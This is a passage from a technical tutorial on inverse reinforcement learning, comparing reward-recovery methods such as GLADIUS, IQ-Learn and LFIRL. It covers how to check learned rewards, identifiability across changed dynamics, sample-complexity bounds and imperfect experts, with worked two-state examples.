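| Nested estimator | Transitions and the linear form of the reward | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
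| Likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues | Transitions and the linear form of the reward | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GLADIUS | Reward of the anchor action | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| IQ-Learn | Neither | 114.13 | 112.98 | 119.18 |
| Behavioural cloning | Neither | 80.55 | 72.17 | 46.45 |

GLADIUS, surprisingly, does better than methods with more information. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the data, which are concentrated at low mileages, where a flexible network fits very closely. In their breakdown of one run, 99.6% of the observations were at mileages of 5 or less. At a mileage of 10, which never occurred in that sample, the true reward was $-10$, while GLADIUS estimated $-9.36$ and the nested estimator $-10.12$. The linear form is more useful for predictions outside the data.

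The large errors for IQ-Learn and cloning are less informative than they look. Neither method's loss includes the known reward of the anchor action, so neither could identify the right reward among those that fit the data. Applying Hotz and Miller's inversion to the cloned policy would have been a fairer test.

The more impressive result came when Kang and colleagues added as many as 100 random variables to the state without marking them as irrelevant. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24% with two such variables to 11.35% with 100. A table of values for the state space with all 100 would have about $10^{130}$ entries.

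The extra Bellman term adds little when the goal is only imitation. On three standard control tasks, GLADIUS and behavioural cloning performed about equally well. The recovered reward becomes useful when incentives change, because an analyst can relabel the old log with the new reward and run offline reinforcement learning on it, still without a transition model. If the transitions change, the analyst has to model them.

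### Diffusion policies and a fixed sequence of steps

Choice probabilities give differences between actions, and for continuous actions the natural counterpart of a difference is a derivative. Since $\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ and $V$ does not depend on the action,

$$\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a|s)=\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The left-hand side is called the score. A diffusion policy generates actions by removing noise step by step, and its network estimates the score by learning which way to move a noisy action to make it more like the expert's. If the expert's actions follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is $(m-a)/\sigma^2$, and integrating it gives $Q=-(a-m)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus an unknown constant for each state.

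*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, from September 2026, builds a method called LFIRL on this identity. After training a diffusion policy on the demonstrations, it performs each step once:

1. Fit a network for $Q$ whose derivative with respect to the action matches the score. An extra term keeps the expert's action ahead of nearby alternatives by a small margin.
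2. Fit a network for $V$ by minimising the average of $e^z-z-1$, where $z=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, over actions from a simple reference policy. The minimum occurs where $e^z$ averages 1, which gives the log-sum-exp without an integral.
3. Fit an offset $b(s)$ for the level of the values in each state, then refit $V$.
4. Fit a reward network to $Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma V(s')$.

The third step has the same ambiguity as IQ-Learn and resolves it similarly, by choosing offsets that keep the squared rewards small. It also assumes that absorbing states have zero reward, which is false in the two-state process, where B is absorbing and has all the reward. The squared quantity again contains a single sampled next state, so random transitions would bias the offsets, and the method does not correct for this.

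#### Speed and accuracy

The experiments covered three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand holding a pen, and a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The next table compares running times in hours. LFIRL's times include training the diffusion policy.

| Task | LFIRL | Fastest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 |
| Block pushing | 0.62 | 1.57 |
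| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 |

LFIRL outputs only a reward, while most of the alternatives also produce a policy. Anyone who wants a policy still has to run reinforcement learning on the recovered reward, as in the evaluation on the mazes and the kitchen. LFIRL therefore saves the most computation for an analyst who wants only the reward.

The correlation between recovered and true rewards, the most direct measure of quality, averaged 0.77 over the six tasks, compared with 0.69 for the single-loop likelihood method and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Removing the offset made the results worse on every task tested, so the choice of small rewards suits these environments, though it is not guaranteed to be correct.

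Performance fell when the number of demonstrations dropped to a half or a quarter, because the score is reliable only near actions that the expert took. LFIRL does not interact with the environment during training, but it also needs a second data set, collected beforehand under the reference policy.

### Requirements of each method

| Method | Model needed? | Interaction needed? | Reward recovered directly? |
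|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | Yes | No | Yes, its parameters are unknowns in the program |
| Choice-probability inversion | Yes, known or estimated | No | No, it follows from the values and the anchor rewards |
| IQ-Learn | No | No with few actions; usually yes with continuous actions | No, it follows from $Q$, and the penalty selects it |
| LS-IQ | No | Yes | No, it follows from $Q$, and the penalty selects it |
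| GLADIUS | No | No | No, it follows from $Q$ and $\zeta$, given the anchor rewards |
| LFIRL | No | No, but it needs recordings from a reference policy | Yes, a network fitted in the last step, with offsets chosen to keep it small |

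## Checking the result: convergence, matching and reusable rewards

Every method so far returns a reward even if something has gone wrong. The inner problem may be unsolved, the policy may match only the recordings it was trained on, or the reward may work in only one environment. Five checks find most of these faults, and it makes sense to start with those that need the least computation.

In the examples below, the two-state expert goes with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The reward that explains this is $\theta=(\log 0.8-10\log 0.2)/9=1.763$ per step in B. The expert makes 1.220 discounted visits to A and 8.780 to B, and its causal entropy is 0.610.

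### The Bellman residual

The cheapest check is whether the inner solver finished. The Bellman residual is the largest difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation:

$$\varepsilon=\max_{s,a}\Big|\,Q(s,a)-r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')\mid s,a]\,\Big|.$$

The contraction property that Kang proves turns this into a bound on the error. If $e$ is the largest error in $Q$, one more sweep would leave an error of at most $\gamma e$ and change $Q$ by at most $\varepsilon$. So $e\le\varepsilon+\gamma e$, which gives $e\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A residual of 0.01 guarantees action values within 0.1 when $\gamma=0.9$, but only within 1 when $\gamma=0.99$.

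This check catches the false match described earlier, where a program stopped at $\theta=0$ because its unfinished policy happened to choose to go half the time. All its action values were zero, so the residual for staying was $0.9\log 2=0.624$.

A large residual isn't always serious, because an error that is the same in every state has no effect on the policy. A small residual can be misleading if the program measures it only at sampled states. When transitions are random, squaring residuals computed from a single sampled next state introduces double-sampling bias. Drawing two next states from a simulator avoids this bias.

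The residual involves no expert data. A program that solves the inner problem perfectly for a reward of zero will pass.

### The dual value and the entropy

At the optimum, the dual value equals the causal entropy of the matching policy. The learner's own entropy is easy to compute, but comparing it with the dual value is less informative than it looks. For an exactly soft-optimal policy,

$$g(\theta)-H(\pi_\theta)=\theta\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_\theta)-\mu_E\big).$$

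The difference is the feature mismatch weighted by the reward parameters $\theta$, so it can be negative, and it is zero whenever $\theta=0$. With several features, a surplus on one can cancel a shortfall on another.

The expert's entropy is a better reference. The dual value equals this entropy plus the divergence from the expert to the learner, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's identity. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the expert and learner behave identically.

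| $\theta$ | Chance of "go" | Visits to B minus the expert's | Dual value minus the learner's entropy | Dual value minus the expert's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.165 | −2.805 | 0 | 1.192 |
| 1 | 0.613 | −0.315 | −0.315 | 0.099 |
| 1.763 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In large problems, the analyst has to estimate the expert's entropy, for example from the negative log-likelihood of a cloned policy on fresh data. An imperfect clone overstates the entropy and makes the gap look too small. Some gap also remains at the optimum if no reward in the class reproduces the expert or if a regulariser constrains the reward, so a persistent gap does not necessarily mean that the optimisation has failed to converge.

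### Held-out demonstrations

Matching the training demonstrations proves little if the reward has many parameters. The analyst should set some demonstrations aside, compute their feature expectations and compare them with the learner's. Including features that the reward does not use also helps, because training does not force those to match.

The comparison needs a standard error. In the example, the discounted time in B has a standard deviation of 0.48 across recordings, so the average of 100 held-out recordings has a standard error of 0.048. A mismatch of 0.09 visits is within two standard errors and so could be noise. But near the optimum, changing $\theta$ by 1 changes the visits by only 0.235, so this mismatch corresponds to an error of about 0.38 in $\theta$, which puts the reward off by more than a fifth.

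### Retraining from scratch

The checks so far have tested the policy trained alongside the reward. The next check is to freeze the reward, discard that policy and train a new one from a random start.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that, in the simulated running task Half-Cheetah, training a policy for longer during reward learning improved that policy but made new policies trained on the learned reward worse. They learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories, not from demonstrations, but the training had the same structure, with the policy and reward improving together. They varied how long the policy trained between rounds of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

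They hypothesise that a well-trained policy collects data mostly from good behaviour, so the reward model learns little about the region between bad behaviour and good, which a newly initialised policy has to cross. The effect did not appear in their small tabular environments. If they are right, inverse reinforcement learning should be at least as susceptible, because expert demonstrations contain even less bad behaviour.

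A second experiment used a two-room world in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The data rarely covered the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes assigned a spuriously high reward there. Some new policies pursued it and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks removed these failures but barely changed the original policy's performance, so testing only that policy would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

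The length of retraining also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct hand-written rewards, then trains new policies on the corrected rewards. These policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in glucose monitoring deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than during the repair. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as the repair used. That is reasonable advice for using such a reward, but a test should run longer to detect rewards that fail with more training.

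Retraining can expose a reward that depends on the policy it was trained alongside, as in the earlier comparison of trust-region and adversarial rewards. Successful retraining is weaker evidence that a reward is correct, since *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks that produced good policies by luck. One of them had learned a function clearly different from the true reward, and its outputs became distorted when a second goal was added to the environment.

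### Retraining under changed dynamics

The last check is to change how the environment responds to actions and train a new policy in it. In the two-state process, suppose the two actions in A swap effects, so that "stay" moves the agent to B and "go" keeps it in A.

Three rewards explain the original expert perfectly:

| Reward | "Stay" | "Go" | Each step in B | Chance of moving to B, original | Chance of moving to B, swapped |
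|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reward | 0 | 0 | 1.763 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Log-policy reward | $\log 0.2=-1.609$ | $\log 0.8=-0.223$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One-off bonus | 0 | 15.871 | 0 | 0.8 | Almost 0 |

All three rewards have the same dual value and the same soft-optimal policy in the original process, so the previous checks cannot distinguish them. After the swap, an agent trained on the state reward still goes to B with probability 0.8. The log-policy reward is higher for the button the expert used to press, so an agent trained on it now stays in A with probability 0.8. If the state reward is the true one, this second agent makes 6.429 visits to B, while the expert would make 8.780. The one-off bonus is worse, since the agent can now collect it at every step without leaving A.

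To score this check, the analyst needs to know what counts as good behaviour in the changed environment. Simulation studies use the true reward. In practice, the analyst can use a few demonstrations recorded under the new dynamics, and here about a dozen choices would usually be enough to tell 0.8 from 0.2.

### All the rewards that fit one expert

The three rewards belong to a family that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe completely. Suppose the expert gives every action some probability. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state and set

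$$r(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')\mid s,a].$$

The expert's policy is then soft-optimal for $r$, and $v is the soft value function. Only rewards of this form have this property. Every choice of $v$ works because, when $r$ is substituted into the soft Bellman equation with $v$ as the values, the expected next value cancels and leaves $Q(s,a)=v(s)+\log\pi_E(a|s)$. Since the expert's probabilities sum to one, the log-sum-exp of $Q$ over actions is $v(s)$ again.

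Setting $v=0$ gives $r=\log\pi_E$, so this reward always reproduces the expert. The state reward comes from $v(A)=16.094$ and $v(B)=17.635$, and the one-off bonus comes from $v(A)=16.094$ and $v(B)=0$. The expert's choices therefore don't determine how much B is worth, or whether going to B is attractive in itself or because of what follows.

Cao and colleagues count $|S||A|$ unknown rewards but only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers in the policy, which leaves one number per state free.

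Any two members of the family differ by potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment, but their bonus depends on the actual next state, so it changes with the dynamics. A table of rewards for states and actions contains the bonus calculated for the old next states, so its entries are no longer correct once the actions swap.

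Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same family and pick one member by a least-squares rule. The rule gives an estimator a definite target, which helps in proving error bounds. They acknowledge that it is a convention and does not show which member the expert had in mind.

### Matching visits does not fix the values

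Kang and colleagues make a related objection, that occupancy matching constrains where the policy goes but does not ensure that a separately learned $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation. Subtracting values from such a $Q$ may therefore not give the right reward.

Kang supports this with an identity. With the entropy bonus included, and with $\pi$ as the softmax of $Q$, it becomes

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\Big(Q(s,a)-r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')\mid s,a]\Big)=\sum_s p_0(s)V_Q(s)-\mathbb E_\pi[r]-H(\pi).$$

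The left side is a single weighted sum of Bellman errors. Matching visits determines the weights, but large positive and negative errors can still cancel.

The softmax of the action values 14.485 for staying, 15.871 for going and 0 in B is exactly the expert's policy, so the visits match too. Under the state reward, the Bellman error is zero for staying, 15.871 for going and $-1.763$ in B. Weighted by the visits, these errors sum to zero, because going contributes $0.976\times15.871=15.484$ and B contributes $-8.780\times1.763=-15.484$. Yet the value of B should be 17.635, not 0. Subtracting the discounted next values from the action values gives the one-off bonus.

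The objection is strongest for methods that learn $Q$ and the reward separately. It does not apply to IQ-Learn, whose reward satisfies the Bellman equation by construction.

### Extra information that identifies the reward

#### A known reward for one action

The first way to fix the free numbers is to know the reward of one action in every state. The anchor-action calculation in the previous section then recovers the rewards of all the other actions. Kang attributes this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

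Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because any assumed values can fit any observed policy. That is true for explaining the log, but prediction in a new environment requires the correct values. In the example, an analyst who sets the reward for staying to zero and the reward in B to its true value of 1.763 recovers the state reward. An analyst who guesses zero for B gets the one-off bonus instead, which fits the log equally well but fails completely after the swap.

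#### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the example, this means staying and going have the same reward in each state, which rules out the log-policy reward and the bonus. The reward in B must then be 1.763 higher than in A.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on this assumption when it tries to separate reward from shaping. Kang proves that the separation works, up to a constant, if several other conditions hold:

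- Transitions are deterministic.
- Every state can follow some other state or itself, and any two states are linked by a chain in which neighbours share a possible predecessor.
- Training reaches an exact equilibrium, with the policy equal to the expert's.

The two-state process satisfies the condition on links because both A and B can follow A, but a corridor in which each state has only one successor does not. With random transitions, the condition becomes that only constant potentials may have the same expected next value under every action. The theorem assumes an exact equilibrium, which real training runs seldom reach, so it offers limited reassurance about the rewards they produce.

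#### The same expert under two sets of dynamics

When neither assumption is safe, the analyst can observe the expert in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of transitions, can determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment has its own policy and values, but the reward is shared, so for every state and action

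$$\log\pi_1(a|s)+v_1(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_1[v_1(s')]=\log\pi_2(a|s)+v_2(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_2[v_2(s')].$$

These are linear equations in $2|S|$ unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward changes no policy, so the equations can determine the reward only up to a constant, and they do so exactly when their rank is $2|S|-1$. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two and three environments. An analyst who knows the transitions can therefore test a pair of environments before recording any expert.

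In the example, the expert moves to B with probability 0.8 before and after the swap. The equations give A the same value in both processes and B a value 1.540 higher than A's. Both actions in A therefore have the same reward, and the reward in B is 1.763 higher. These rewards equal the state reward plus a constant.

Satisfying the rank condition may not be enough in practice. Suppose that instead of swapping the actions, the second environment makes "go" fail one time in twenty. The rank is still 3, as required, but the expert would choose "go" with probability 0.7986 under the state reward and 0.8 under the log-policy reward. Telling these probabilities apart at two standard errors would take over 300,000 recorded choices.

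Two discount factors help only if the analyst knows them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* tested a grid of discount factor pairs on demonstrations from two experts in a toy environment. Every pair produced a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour and was unique up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, so a unique reward can still be wrong if the assumed discount factors are wrong.

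### Choosing which dynamics to demonstrate

Demonstrations are often hard to collect and simulators easy to change, so it is worth choosing the dynamics under which to record the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose from a fixed list of dynamics before each demonstration.

One way to measure the information an environment provides about the reward is by the curvature of its soft value as a function of the reward weights. High curvature means that a small change in the reward visibly changes the expert's behaviour. No number of demonstrations will help identify the reward where the curvature is zero, which happens with potential shaping and with rewards in states that no policy can reach.

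The method has two phases:

1. Cycle through the listed dynamics until the reward estimate is reliable.
2. For each dynamics, compare the information it offers with the information already collected in the same directions. Record the expert where the ratio is largest, update the reward and repeat.

The second phase needs no extra reinforcement learning runs, because it reuses the policies from the reward update.

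After the first phase, the worst shortfall in return plus entropy across the listed environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many reward directions the list can reveal, not on its length. Dynamics outside the list incur an additional error from reward directions that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations cannot remove this error, so it matters which environments are on the list, as well as which are chosen from it.

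Villin and colleagues tested this on random processes with 20 states, five actions and ten available dynamics. The table gives the worst shortfall on 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Two phases | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
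| One fixed environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Most of the gain on the evenly varied list comes from using several environments rather than one. Careful selection helps when some environments are redundant and others unusual. In a set of 100 random mazes, active selection from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The mazes it selected often had every goal blocked. If an expert wanders evenly through such a maze, we can infer that the reachable squares all have the same reward.

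The proof needs the first phase, but the experiments gave better results without it, so this requirement seems stricter than necessary. The experiments used small tabular problems and an expert that was exactly soft-optimal with a known entropy weight, so it is unknown whether the advantage carries over to robots and neural networks.

### How many demonstrations

Earlier guarantees for a single environment bounded the excess loss by a term that shrank as $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ recorded trajectories and grew as the square of the task length. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved the bound to order $1/n$ for entropy-regularised min-max problems with linear rewards.

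The improvement comes from the shape of the dual function. Noise in the expert's feature expectations shifts the minimum by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. Because the function is flat at its minimum, the loss rises only with the square of the shift, which is of order $1/n$. With an entropy weight of 1 and probability at least $1-\delta$, their bound is

$$(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)^\top \mathsf H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)\;\lesssim\;\frac{d_\star\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\lambda_\star n^2}.$$

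Here $\theta_\star$ is the best weight vector in the class, $\mathsf H$ is the curvature of the dual at $\theta_\star$, $\lambda_\star$ is the smallest curvature in any direction, and $B$ bounds the total features of a trajectory. The effective dimension $d_\star$ equals the number of features if transitions are deterministic and the class contains the expert's reward, but can be larger otherwise. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant. The excess divergence from the expert's trajectories has a bound of the same order.

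For the expert who goes with probability 0.8, the same reasoning gives a standard error of about $2.04/\sqrt n$ for $\theta$ and an average excess loss of about $0.49/n$. With 100 recordings these are 0.20 and 0.005. Ten times as many recordings cut the excess loss by a factor of ten, whereas guaranteeing the same reduction from a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ would take a hundred times as many. The error in $\theta$ falls only as $n^{-1/2}$, because the fast rate applies to its square.

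The expert who goes half the time gives a more precise estimate of the reward's size, with a standard error of $0.87/\sqrt n$. This is because an expert who almost always goes behaves nearly the same under a wide range of large rewards.

The theorem assumes that tasks have a fixed length, that features and weights are bounded, and that the learner has access to the dynamics. The dual must curve in every direction, so the analyst must first remove any shaping directions. The sample must be large enough for the dual to be roughly quadratic around its minimum. With ten recordings in the example, there is an 11% chance that the expert leaves A at the first step every time, in which case the best $\theta$ is infinite. Another version of the theorem has no minimum sample size, but its constants are larger. The expert need not visit every state. Its reward need not belong to the class either, but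 if it doesn't, the guarantee is relative to the best reward in the class.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no estimator can improve on this order for the weights when transitions are deterministic and the class is correct. Behavioural cloning achieves the same order with a suitable policy class. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has the statistical advantage when a few reward features explain an expert with a complicated policy, and cloning has it when the policy is simpler than the reward.

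### Imperfect experts

The entropy model treats mistakes as weak preferences. If someone wants to reach B as much as this expert does, but slips often enough to go there only half the time, the inferred reward is 0.693 instead of 1.763. Testing on held-out data will not reveal the problem, because the model also fits the slips.

Villin and colleagues show that a suboptimal expert adds an error proportional to its suboptimality in their method of choosing dynamics. Kim and colleagues bound each demonstrator's suboptimality instead of modelling it, and prove that pooling the data can be worse than that. They construct cases where a mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour, yet a maximum-entropy or ranking method recovers a reward under which the truly optimal policy is suboptimal by a fixed amount.

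Their own method can succeed without any near-optimal demonstrator. For each wrong reward, it needs some demonstrator whose declared bound rules that reward out, which requires the bound to be nearly tight. Demonstrators who fail in different ways can therefore be more useful than many who fail in the same way.
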